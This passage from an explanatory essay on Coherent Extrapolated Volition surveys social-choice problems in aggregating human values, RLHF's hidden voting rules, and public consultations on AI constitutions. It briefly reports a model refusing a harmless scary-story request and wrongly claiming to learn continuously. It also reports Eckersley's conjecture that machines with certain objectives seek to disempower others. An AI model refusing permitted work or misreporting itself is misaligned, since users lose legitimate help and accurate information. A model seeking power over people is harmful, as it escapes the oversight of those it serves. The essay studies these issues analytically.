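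On their view, informed preferences solve only part of the problem. Such preferences are a reasonable guide when people change their minds because they have learned something. But someone may also take up an art form in order to come to love it, or drift into new tastes. Her later preferences are then no better informed than her earlier ones, so the machine can't choose between them by working out what she would want if she knew more.

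Much of this criticism applies more to systems that learn a score from people's choices than to Yudkowsky's proposal. His 2001 design was supposed to look for the reasons behind a programmer's instructions, and CEV allows for muddled wishes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention CEV only briefly, objecting that it is far from clear how anyone would put it into practice.

They think an AI system that serves one person should meet the standard of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume he knows what Fred wants. If Fred faces a hard choice, the assistant helps him understand it and leaves the decision to him. The assistant lets Fred's values change without manipulating them, and refuses to harm other people on Fred's behalf. The authors think developers could train systems to meet this standard using people's judgements of good assistance.

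This aim is much more modest than working out Fred's volition, and it looks more achievable. But the assistant still has to know which ways of influencing Fred count as manipulation, a question the stories of Bob and Diana left unsettled. It also relies on Fred being there to correct it tomorrow. A machine about to reshape the world based on Fred's extrapolated wishes might not give him that chance.

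## Whose wishes count, and can they be combined?

Even if a machine understood Fred perfectly, it would still have to consider some eight billion other people, many of whom want things that Fred doesn't. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid choosing among their moralities by referring the hard questions back to humanity. Seth Baum (2020) replied in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that humanity's view depends on how individual people's views are combined, so there is no single view to consult.

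Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, split the problem into standing (whose views count), measurement (how the machine finds out what those views are) and aggregation (how it combines them). The designers have to settle all of this before the machine starts. They can't leave standing to a vote, because they would first have to decide who votes on it, just as men already had the vote when they voted to give it to American women.

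### Who is in the count?

CEV starts from the wishes of everyone alive when the machine runs. One of Yudkowsky's reasons for including everyone was that favouring any group would give the others a motive to fight over the machine.

He tested this on an unlikely case in which al-Qaeda programmers are about to build a superintelligence and are careful enough to worry that they may be wrong about something. They would ignore advice to adopt his values, just as he would ignore advice to implement the Qur'an. But both sides might accept a rule to include everyone's wishes and extrapolate them far enough for people to outgrow their mistakes, because each side would expect the result to prove it right.

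This is a good argument against favouring some living adults over others, because any adult could end up on the losing side. It helps less with those who can't give or take advice.

Yudkowsky preferred to extrapolate people's wishes collectively rather than separately, partly because of infants. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult, though her parents plan for her to be one. He feared that a machine extrapolating each infant's wishes separately might turn her into a very capable mind that never became recognisably human. He guessed that about 95% of people would want to prevent this, and a collective procedure would let them. He also admitted that a later civilisation might condemn him for this choice.

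People who don't exist yet are at greater risk of having their wishes ignored. Baum cites evidence that people value future generations less than the present one, and the Earth may stay habitable for a few billion years, so the people left out could vastly outnumber those counted. Yudkowsky answered that living people care about the future and that some of the key decisions are rightly theirs. Counting future people directly would also be awkward, because which people will exist depends on what the machine does. Baum gives the example of technologically enhanced humans. Most Americans in one poll opposed several kinds of enhancement, so a machine that counted only today's humans might never allow enhanced humans to exist, even though they would presumably have wanted to.

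Yudkowsky would let humanity decide whether to admit chimpanzees in a later round. The philosopher Adrià Moret has proposed a version of CEV that includes all sentient beings from the start, so that animals wouldn't have to rely on human sympathy. The two versions may give similar results if people would care a great deal about animals once they knew more, but otherwise the results could differ enormously. Baum imagines livestock farms run by robots that learn their values from the managers and might treat the animals worse than human farmhands do. Robots that also learned from the animals might find kinder methods or release them.

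Digital minds are easy to copy. If every copy had a vote, one program that doubled its copies 33 times would outnumber humanity. But Baum thinks that denying votes to minds as sophisticated as ours, merely because there were too many of them, would resemble apartheid, under which South Africa's white minority denied the vote to the black majority. He also mentions Roman Yampolskiy's advice not to build machines that would deserve a vote. Following that advice would avoid the dilemma, but it might mean giving up some of the most useful machines.

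If the group whose wishes count starts too narrow, it can be hard to widen, because the people left out have no vote and depend on those inside choosing to admit them. Starting very wide is also risky, since the people this adds might outvote everyone else and then change the rules.

### Watching and asking

The difficulties of finding out what one person wants also arise here, because different ways of measuring wishes favour different outcomes. Baum's example is an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learns by watching her will hurry, while one that asks her how cars ought to drive will save energy, and either behaviour could reflect her real view.

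The differences can be very large. A review of 41 studies of how people value the future found yearly discount rates from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a benefit a hundred years away counts for nearly 490 times as much as the same benefit today, while at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Some of this range arises because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of it to the methods.

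Measuring idealised views instead doesn't make the choice neutral. The philosopher David Benatar concluded that having children is wrong, a view that would end the human species if everyone acted on it. Baum presumes that Benatar did not start out wanting this, and treats him as a case in which careful thought made a person's view worse. A single example is weak evidence, and Baum acknowledges that nobody may know how common such cases are. He also doubts that growing up together would make people nicer, as Yudkowsky hopes. Groups are prone to conformity and favouritism, and many of the best moral philosophers worked largely alone.

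Animals and future people can't tell us their wishes, so somebody has to speak for them. Whoever chooses these proxies may control more votes than all living humans have.

### Going round in circles

Suppose the machine has solved all this and has a complete ranking from each of three people, who are deciding whether it should first cure ageing (A), end poverty (B) or restore wild nature (C). Baum uses the same pattern of rankings, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785.

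| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cal | C | A | B |

Suppose Ann and Cal prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cal prefer C to A. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a circle, like those of Omohundro's traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago. Whoever sets the order of voting can choose the winner. To get A, for example, they first hold a vote between B and C, which B wins, and then one between B and A, which A wins.

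The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the last century that a better voting rule can't remove this kind of trouble without causing some other kind. He asked for a rule that meets four conditions:

- It accepts any rankings people might have and returns a complete group ranking with no circles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
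- No single person's preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all four conditions when a finite group of two or more people ranks three or more options. Majority voting between pairs of options fails the first condition, as in the example of Ann, Ben and Cal.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related theorem in the 1970s. It covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance, where at least three options can win. Under any such rule, either one person always gets their favorite of those options, or someone can sometimes get a better result by lying about their ranking.

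CEV does not have to meet all of Arrow's conditions. It can leave options unranked when people disagree about them, although doing nothing also has consequences. It also doesn't have to handle every possible set of rankings if extrapolation brings people closer together, as Yudkowsky hoped it would. He argued that hatreds tend to cancel out because each side wants the opposite of what the other wants. Gandhi and Martin Luther King wished everyone well, so their wishes add up. He also expected more knowledge to remove disagreements that rest on factual mistakes. That seems right for many political quarrels, but Ann, Ben and Cal could agree on every fact and still rank their three projects differently.

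### How much does each person care?

Arrow's theorem also assumes that the rule sees only rankings. A machine that knew how strongly people felt could do more. Suppose it scores each outcome for each person:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Cal | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 16 | 24 |

The rankings are the same as before, but there is no longer a circle, and C wins easily. Ann and Ben only slightly prefer B to C, while Cal strongly prefers C.

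The total makes sense only if one point means the same for everyone. Multiplying all Ann's scores by ten doesn't change her ranking or her choices, even between gambles, but it changes the totals to 105, 70 and 69, so A wins. The machine therefore can't learn from Ann's behavior which set of scores to use. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that taking strengths of preference into account doesn't remove Arrow's problem unless the rule can also compare those strengths between people.

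The designers could give everyone the same scale, with 0 for their worst outcome and 1 for their best. That treats a person with mild preferences as if she cared as much as someone in agony. It also makes the result depend on the list of outcomes, because adding a horrible one squeezes the others together near the top. Brain readings might help, since some states are plainly worse than others, but somebody would have to decide which activity in one person's brain corresponds to which activity in another's.

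Some people also refuse to trade certain values for anything. Baum imagines one person who thinks nobody should ever be allowed to pollute heavily and another who thinks nobody should ever restrict how people drive. A machine might measure these opposing wishes as infinitely strong. It could cap their strength, but neither person would accept the capped version as their view.

CEV's coherence rule depends partly on how strongly people hold their wishes. Yudkowsky wrote that a "minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity" might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. A shared wish gains weight as more people hold it, feel it strongly or have a settled philosophy behind it. It loses weight as others oppose it, though muddled opposition counts for less. Yudkowsky gave no formula. On one possible reading, weight is the number of people multiplied by the strength of their preference, so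 the 10% would have to care more than six times as much as the 60% to prevail.

The rule would protect a minority that cares deeply about something most people barely notice. It would also give extra weight to fanatics, who tend to have strong feelings and settled philosophies. Someone who can see both sides of a question might count as muddled.

Later in the same paper Yudkowsky demoted this rule too, along with the one that made it easier to prevent things than to bring them about. He worried that people who began with a rule of compromise could never get rid of it, because they would have to compromise on how to do so. This leaves the paper without a definite rule for combining wishes in the first run, which needs one. He would have let the machine extrapolate to different distances, and in two different orders, to see whether people's wishes agreed, and had it give up if they still didn't.

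The theorem about lying matters less for a machine that reads minds instead of ballots, but people could still try to change what it finds. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, counts CEV among the designs vulnerable to this manipulation. GCRI's summary of the paper mentions that someone might try to change who makes up society, through fertility policy or genocide. This undermines one of Yudkowsky's reasons for including everybody, which was to give people nothing to fight over.

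### Contradictions that everyone shares

Wishes can be impossible to combine even when nobody disagrees. Baum and Slavkovik's *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* separates social aggregation, which combines different people's values, from moral aggregation, which combines different moral considerations. Arrow's theorem concerns social aggregation, but Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) argues that moral aggregation is the more serious problem for AI.

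He drew on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about which populations are better than others. One theorem uses four principles that many people find plausible. In a hypothetical world H, one billion people all have wonderful lives, at a welfare level of 100.

1. Making everyone in a population happier and adding more people with lives worth living does not make things worse. So raise the billion to 101 and add a huge number of people at level 1. The new world is at least as good as H.
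2. If enough of the people are badly off, an equal world of the same size can be at least as good, even at a level only slightly above theirs. So a world where everyone is at level 2 is at least as good as the mixed one.
3. If two equal worlds have the same number of people, the happier one is better. So a world where everyone is at level 3 is better still.
4. Some world of very happy people is at least as good as any world, however large, whose people have lives barely worth living. If H is such a world, H is at least as good as the world at level 3.

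The first three steps imply that the world at level 3 is better than H, but the fourth implies that it isn't. Even if all eight billion people held these four principles, and so agreed completely, the machine still could not rank the worlds.

Eckersley concluded that a machine making high-stakes decisions should not have an objective that ranks every outcome with certainty. It might instead leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. At least two of the four comparisons then have to stay open, because any three of them settle the last. Or it might assign probabilities to different rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one link in the circle, so the chances of breaking each link must add up to at least 1. With n links, at least one principle therefore has a chance of

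1/n

or more of being broken, which is 25% in this example. However the machine spreads its doubts, it can't make all four principles safe.

This represents the problem honestly but leaves open what the machine should do. Eckersley suggested that an uncertain machine might do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random or do more research, but thought none of these ideal. He also conjectured, without proof, that powerful machines with certain, open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower others, while uncertain ones will do so only when others threaten a wide range of objectives. A machine that doesn't know which future is best may still seek control over resources that would be useful in most of them.

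### The selfish 80%

In Yudkowsky's own worst case, only 20% of people care about kindness after extrapolation. Ordinary selfishness would stop the other 80% from voting to send themselves to hell. But they might vote to let anyone with a computer do anything with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them, because the 80% would lose nothing by it. They might also vote to exclude the 20% from the count.

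One precaution is a bill of rights that no majority can repeal. When a questioner pressed him on this, Yudkowsky asked how the machine would know which rights are inalienable. It can only learn that from people, and if most extrapolated people don't recognise a right, enforcing it means imposing a minority's moral opinion on everyone else. The questioner said he wanted the right to protect people only from interference in their own lives. Yudkowsky replied that this would permanently build individualism into the design, and that he wasn't sure individualism was correct.

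He guessed that humanity's chosen successor to CEV would include a bill of rights anyway. If the programmers feared it would not, they could refuse to launch the machine, or start again from an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people.

Yudkowsky's argument against building in a permanent rule that nobody may lose their place in the count is weaker than it looks, because giving every living person a place is also a moral opinion that the programmers impose. Dennis, a character in the 2004 paper who thinks he should own the world, does not share it. If the programmers may impose that opinion in the first round, it isn't obvious why they may not also forbid the 80% to undo it in the second. Yudkowsky's stronger argument is that the programmers might get the rule wrong. Nobody could ever repeal it, so it would have to be right the first time, and it might turn out badly in a world of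 copied minds.

Requiring more agreement would protect the 20%, but it would also give small groups a veto. If the machine needed 99% support to cure ageing, a 2% minority who thought that people ought to die of old age could block the cure for everyone else.

### Bargaining with a torturer

Another way to protect minorities is to replace voting with negotiation. Each extrapolated person has a delegate, and the machine does whatever the delegates agree on. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, has argued that this kind of bargaining rewards people who want to hurt others.

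The reason lies in what happens if the talks fail. Suppose that the machine would then draw one of 100 delegates at random and carry out that delegate's wishes. Ninety-nine of them want much the same pleasant future, which each values at 10. The last wants to torture all the others, which each of them values at −1,000. For an ordinary delegate, failed talks are worth

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1

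The 99 would therefore be better off with any deal worth more than −0.1 to them, even one worth 0 that lets the torturer punish them all more mildly. If he had only wanted to collect stamps, failed talks would have been worth about 9.9 to them, and he could have extracted almost nothing. Even crueller wishes would give him more bargaining power still.

One reply is that CEV would discount such wishes, as it discounts Fred's hatred of Steve. But Fred hoped to outgrow his hatred, while someone who regards punishing heretics as a sacred duty may wish to be more zealous. Another reply is that every formula for CEV is a provisional attempt at the right answer, so a formula that leads to torture is a bad attempt that somebody should correct. Cederborg objects that this makes the aim immune to criticism, since any bad result will count against the formula and never against the idea of doing what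 a group wants. A Last Judge might reject the outcome, but a judge could also check any other goal, so having one is no reason to choose CEV.

Cederborg would give each person real influence over whether the machine adopts wishes about her, which would take away the torturer's advantage. Some defenders of CEV want something similar, with each person's wishes counting most inside her own boundaries, as they do in a private home. Cederborg thinks a machine with this rule would no longer do what a group wants, and so would not be a form of CEV.

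The rule that wishes about other people need those people's permission has to have exceptions. A murderer would presumably like to reject the wish that somebody stop him, and an infant can't accept or reject her parents' wish that she grow up. Somebody would have to decide which wishes need permission, and that looks like writing part of a bill of rights.

### The vote inside a chatbot

Developers already combine many people's wishes when they train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model that guides training learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. These people often disagree, but the reward model gives each answer only one score.

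Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the usual method of fitting these scores ranks answers by Borda count, given unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly at random. The Borda count is an old voting rule that ranks options by how often they win across all their comparisons. With three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third.

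Suppose three people rank the answers A, B, C and two people rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so A wins under majority rule. Borda chooses B, by 7 points to 6. This isn't clearly a mistake, since nobody puts B last and two people put A last. But if C had not been on the list, Borda would have chosen A. Arrow's third condition forbids letting the presence of C, an answer nobody ranks first, decide between A and B.

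People can also get a result they prefer by lying about their rankings. If the three people who prefer A pretend to rank B last, B falls to 4 points, C rises to 5 and A wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the people who supply comparisons for RLHF have the same kind of incentive.

They also describe an imaginary chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of welfare when the chatbot mentions the grants and 20% gain 20. Mentioning the grants raises average welfare by 3.2 points, but when users compare an answer that mentions them with one that doesn't, four out of five prefer the one that doesn't. The comparisons don't record how much the answer matters to each person.

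They partly address this by having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer, which can reveal that people disagree. Their method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in a dataset that mixed judgements of the two. Developers would still have to decide what to do about such conflicts.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of training on preferences contains some rule for collective decisions, whether or not its designers chose one. It also notes that this training differs from voting, because a chatbot can give an enormous variety of answers while an election has a short list of candidates, and because the model changes as developers collect more comparisons.

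Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much welfare a bad rule could lose in the worst case. They define a method's distortion as the best average welfare any policy could achieve, divided by the average welfare the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means average welfare is half of what it could have been.

In their model, people can have different values, scored from 0 to 1, and each person chooses between two answers with some randomness. As in the earlier tea and coffee formula, β measures how reliably people choose what they value. If β is 5, someone who values one answer 0.2 more than another picks it 73% of the time, and someone who values it 0.6 more picks it 95% of the time. How often a person picks an answer therefore gives some information about how strongly they prefer it. But much of this information is lost because each person may make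 only one comparison and the data mix everyone together.

They proved that if each person makes one comparison, every possible method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

for some population. When β is 5, this is about 2.5, so even the best method can leave people with about 39% of the welfare they could have had. For large β, the Borda count's worst case is at least about twice as bad as this limit. RLHF can do much worse, because developers also keep the trained model close to the original one. Its worst-case distortion can then grow exponentially with β, and it has no limit at all if the pairs of answers are chosen in certain correlated ways.

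Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, finds a mixture of answers that no rival mixture would beat in a majority of comparisons. It would choose A in the example with five voters, and would give Ann's, Ben's and Cal's projects equal chances of being picked. Gölz and colleagues showed that its worst case matches the theoretical limit, even when the model has to stay close to the original. This guarantee covers the worst possible populations, and real ones may lose far less. But the limit exists because comparisons reveal too little about how much each person cares, so a cleverer way of counting them can't remove it.

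## What happens when people are asked what AI should do?

When people choose between two chatbot answers, developers learn which one they prefer but not why. Some companies and researchers have therefore asked people to describe how AI should behave. These consultations are far smaller than the survey of all humanity that Yudkowsky imagined, but the organisers still had to decide whose views to count, how to gather them and how to combine them.

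### One rule, from voters to training

In 2023 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and a research group called the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to help write a chatbot's constitution, a list of principles that guides its training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in enough detail to follow a single rule through it.

The organisers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population by age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor answers. The filter excluded people who had no interest in chatbots but might still be affected by them.

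Participants voted to agree, disagree or pass on short statements, and after 30 votes they could add their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on the constitution Anthropic already used for Claude. Participants cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, including "AI should never control humans", "The AI should not have the ambition to rule or lead humans" and "AI should not rule human".

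The organisers then removed statements they judged to be duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they cut a demand that the AI report illegal activity, because the chatbot could not report anything. They kept the three statements about ruling humans.

Next, software sorted the voters into two groups according to how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. The organisers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' estimated rates of agreement:

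consensus = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

Multiplying penalises a statement that one group dislikes, even if most people overall support it. Two imaginary statements with the same overall support show the effect:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
| Second statement | 95% | 70% | 86% | 0.67 |

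The first would have entered the constitution and the second would not, because the cut-off was 0.723. The organisers chose that cut-off only because it gave the public's constitution 95 statements, to match the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own.

All three statements about ruling humans passed. The organisers merged and reworded them as one instruction: "Choose the response that is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans." It became one of 75 equally weighted principles.

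In training, a language model wrote pairs of answers to prompts, and a model used the principles to choose between them. Those choices became the training signal. The participants never judged any answers, so a model decided what the principles required in each case.

### Rules that nobody could dislike

Participants agreed with one another more than American politics might suggest. On the median statement, the shares agreeing and disagreeing differed by 75 percentage points, as they would if 85% agreed and 10% disagreed.

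Some of that agreement was easy to reach. One principle is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which few people could oppose and which gives a model very little guidance. The method also discarded hard questions. It rejected a statement that put the common good above individual rights, and another that put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare, because the two groups disagreed about them. CEV would likewise act only where wishes cohere, but a chatbot still has to answer people who ask about taxes or vaccination.

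About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. Part of this overlap came from the organisers, who had borrowed seven of their starting statements from Anthropic's constitution. Participants voted for at least five of these, including the one against torture and slavery, and they reappear almost word for word in the public's constitution. Huang and colleagues, however, thought that their starting statements had made little difference to the outcome.

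The choice of participants mattered too. Anthropic's constitution had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer countries. The Americans' constitution had none specifically about this, although the organisers had offered them a statement on respecting non-Western perspectives.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The multiplication does protect a minority if its members vote alike and the software recognises them as a group. But if 50 people scattered through a group of 700 objected to a rule that everyone else liked, agreement in that group would still be 93%, and their objection would hardly affect the score.

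Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the public's rules by training two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Its answers to political questions were slightly less like those of Americans of any ideology, apparently because it declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for impartiality, so following their wishes would make a model's answers less like their own.

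Some results were probably not what anyone wanted. When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused, in line with a principle favouring the "least scary" response. When they asked whether it could learn new things, it said it was learning continuously, while the other model said its knowledge was fixed by training. The public's constitution favours answers that show learning from mistakes, but it also calls for honesty, and the model had been given no rule for resolving conflicts between principles.

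These are selected examples. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for individual principles.

### Which value is wiser?

A vote on slogans may not show what people mean by them. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to find out by asking about choices. They gave a representative sample of 500 Americans three deliberately divisive requests for advice, including one about abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to in responding, and wrote up the answer as a "values card".

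One card might describe helping the woman make her own choice without imposing an agenda. Another might describe helping her find people with more life experience who could give her perspective. These are closer to each other than "pro-choice" and "follow your religious leader" are, and one adviser could do both.

The participants then compared pairs of cards and said which value was wiser in that situation. A value counts as wiser if someone who had learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, perhaps because it keeps what mattered in the other and adds something. The researchers used these judgements to link the cards into what they called a moral graph, then looked for the values at the top. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had labelled these women as experts.

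About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. These figures are encouraging, but participants were judging a diagram, since Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on it to future work. People might judge the graph less favorably once a model had used someone else's value to advise their daughter.

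Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, let 5,734 people revise their views together using a system named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small British groups wrote down their opinions on questions such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. A language model drafted a statement for each group, the members criticised it, and the model revised it.

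Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions. These results are evidence that some disagreements shrink when people consider them together, as Yudkowsky hoped, though they did not concern how AI should behave.

It is harder to say why disagreement fell. The researchers trained the system to write statements that would win the group's approval. People may have learned from each other, or a skilful draft may have moved them towards its position, and disagreement would fall either way. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that researchers have done relatively little to test how well such tools work.

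### A thousand people and OpenAI's rulebook

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Roughly a third of them lived in the United States, and all of them could read English.

Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking, without reading the Model Spec itself. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

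The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with each other. It also depends on the model that did the ranking, as OpenAI acknowledged. The Spec is open to interpretation, and earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model read it.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, concentrating on preferences that many participants shared. An internal review then adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for this review, which was that someone judging one answer at a time may see no harm in a persuasive political message, while a company that could send a million of them has to consider mass manipulation. But OpenAI did not check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they meant. *Our approach to the Model Spec* later described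 collective alignment as something the company is still investing in.

### Truth, warmth and guardrails

People who use the same word may want different things. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyses answers from an earlier project, PRISM, in which 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI should always behave.

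Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted every side so they could decide for themselves, and others wanted unpopular claims that they thought polite society suppressed. A chatbot that relies on expert consensus would please the first group, but the last group would see it as a censor.

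Other requests conflicted. Of the 15% who mentioned how human an AI should seem, 57% wanted it to be more human and 33% were against this. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% didn't. These percentages are rough, because two people who independently coded the same answers agreed only moderately. The answers were also short, so they reflect what came to mind first.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale mention a similar problem between countries. Participants in another project, the Global AI Dialogues, broadly agreed that AI used in education should be accessible. The Nigerians took this to mean good output, while the Japanese and Germans took it to mean personalisation. A rule calling for accessible AI could have passed in all three countries without specifying what to build.

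What people ask for also depends on how they are asked. *Beyond Preferences* (2026, not the paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) compares the PRISM answers with the reasons other people gave for preferring particular chatbot responses. Words about tone appeared in 25.5% of the general answers but only 3.6% of the specific reasons. Words about fairness appeared in 11.5% and 0.7%. Perhaps people care less about fairness than they claim, but it may not have been at stake in most of the responses they judged.

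*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses a larger dataset, Community Alignment, in which more than 3,000 people in five countries made over 200,000 choices between pairs of options. Researchers still have to infer people's reasons for their choices.

### Still asking for box A

Anthropic ran the largest consultation. In December 2025, it invited Claude users to be interviewed by a version of Claude. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. The Next Web dates the results to March 2026.

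The interviewer asked Claude users what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and Claude sorted each answer into one main category. The most common category, at 18.8%, was doing better work. Only 9.4% mainly wanted AI to solve problems such as disease and poverty. But "for you" invites a personal answer, and the sample included only Claude users. *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when YouGov gave a representative sample of Americans a list of 17 hopes for AI, 48% put curing diseases among their top three.

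The interviews sometimes got past a person's first answer. Many people began by asking for more productivity, and when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they talked about time with their families. This is a short step from what someone asks for to what they want, like telling Fred that the diamond is in box B. The moral graph involves a similar step, in which people are asked which value is wiser. But in both cases the answer comes from people as they are now. Nobody predicted what they would want after years of learning, and no one has a way to check such a prediction.

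The agreement in these studies is therefore weak evidence about whether humanity's volitions would cohere. People who agree on a vague rule may disagree once they see what it requires, and learning more may resolve other disagreements. The questions were also mostly about today's chatbots and politics. Someone's view on whether a chatbot should sound friendly reveals little about what they would want a superintelligence to do.

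The people consulted had no power to enforce their answers either. Anthropic says its interviews help shape how it builds Claude, and OpenAI's reviewers could reject any proposal. In the YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and 20% trusted the federal government. AI companies came last, at 15%.

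## Would another goal be safer than human wishes?

Several writers have kept the idea of a single top-level goal but looked for one that is easier to specify, because nobody can check CEV's predictions of what people would want. Waser chose cooperation, Goertzel chose a more consistent version of what people already believe, and Hibbard chose human happiness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered telling the machine to do whatever is morally right.

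### A goal of cooperation

Waser thought it dangerous to rely on one supergoal, but his own design also has one. *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines* (Waser, 2010) describes a hierarchy that runs from an "abstract invariant super-goal" down to emotions, sensations and reflexes. He meant the lower levels to keep the machine's behaviour roughly correct while it was immature, or if it malfunctioned or was sabotaged.

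He based the content of the goal on the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt's definition of morality as whatever suppresses or regulates selfishness and makes cooperative social life possible. A machine with this goal needs to know what Fred is trying to do now and whether its own actions help or hinder him, not what he would want after fifty more years of growing up. In one version, the machine promotes the conscious, willed goals of every agent, itself included, and gives equal importance to the number and diversity of the goals it advances.

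That wording doesn't specify how to combine the number of goals with their diversity. Suppose one plan fulfils nine goals of the same kind, and another fulfils six goals of four different kinds. If the machine adds number and diversity, both plans score 10. If it multiplies them, the first scores 9 and the second scores 24. The machine also needs a rule for counting goals, since "have dinner" is one goal or a dozen depending on how someone divides it. And the wording would count a bully's wish to humiliate his neighbour, because that is a conscious, willed goal.

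Waser later offered a more definite measure. Almost every agent, whatever it wants, does better if it survives, improves itself, thinks clearly, uses resources efficiently, avoids fraud and belongs to a community. He proposed judging an action by how much it helps or hinders other individuals in these respects, so the bully's plan would presumably score badly because of what it does to his neighbour. The machine could average over many cases to score a type of action, such as lying, and use that score to decide whether a particular result was worth a lie. Waser hoped to add diversity and justice to the measure but had not yet done so.

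He thought that consequences are what finally matter but that nobody can predict them reliably, so the machine would often have to follow firm rules instead of calculating every decision. The moral emotions that the machine can't rewrite would make it follow these rules, and one of them would stop any machine from wanting to be without peers. He also preferred a machine with a broadly human kind of mind, because people understand human minds better than alien ones.

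Waser's goal does not distinguish between people and machines. He thought it selfish to save humanity no matter the harm to other civilisations, and expected such selfishness to put humanity in more danger. This answers part of Baum's question about whose views count, though people may not like the answer. A machine that gives everyone's goals equal weight could favour ten billion digital minds over eight billion humans. The emphasis on diversity might protect the humans, but that depends on the missing formula.

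The emotions give Waser's machine something that can count against its supergoal, which Yudkowsky's design lacks. But the designers would derive both the supergoal and the emotions from the same definition of morality, so a mistake in that definition could spoil both.

### Would cooperation pay?

Waser (2008), in *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*, looked for an ethics towards which intelligent agents naturally tend. His evidence came from evolution, human history and the economic advantages of working together. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) summarises his position as the view that Friendly AI is essentially inevitable. If he is right, his goal would survive small errors, because a machine that starts out slightly too selfish will learn to be less so. In Omohundro's argument, by contrast, the machine protects such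 an error along with the rest of its goal.

The standard model for this question is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two agents choose whether to help or cheat. If both help, each gets 3 points, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the helper gets nothing. In a single round, an agent gets more points by cheating, whatever the other agent does.

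Now suppose that after every round there is a probability w of another, and that the other agent helps until someone cheats it, then never helps again. An agent that always helps can expect

3 / (1 − w)
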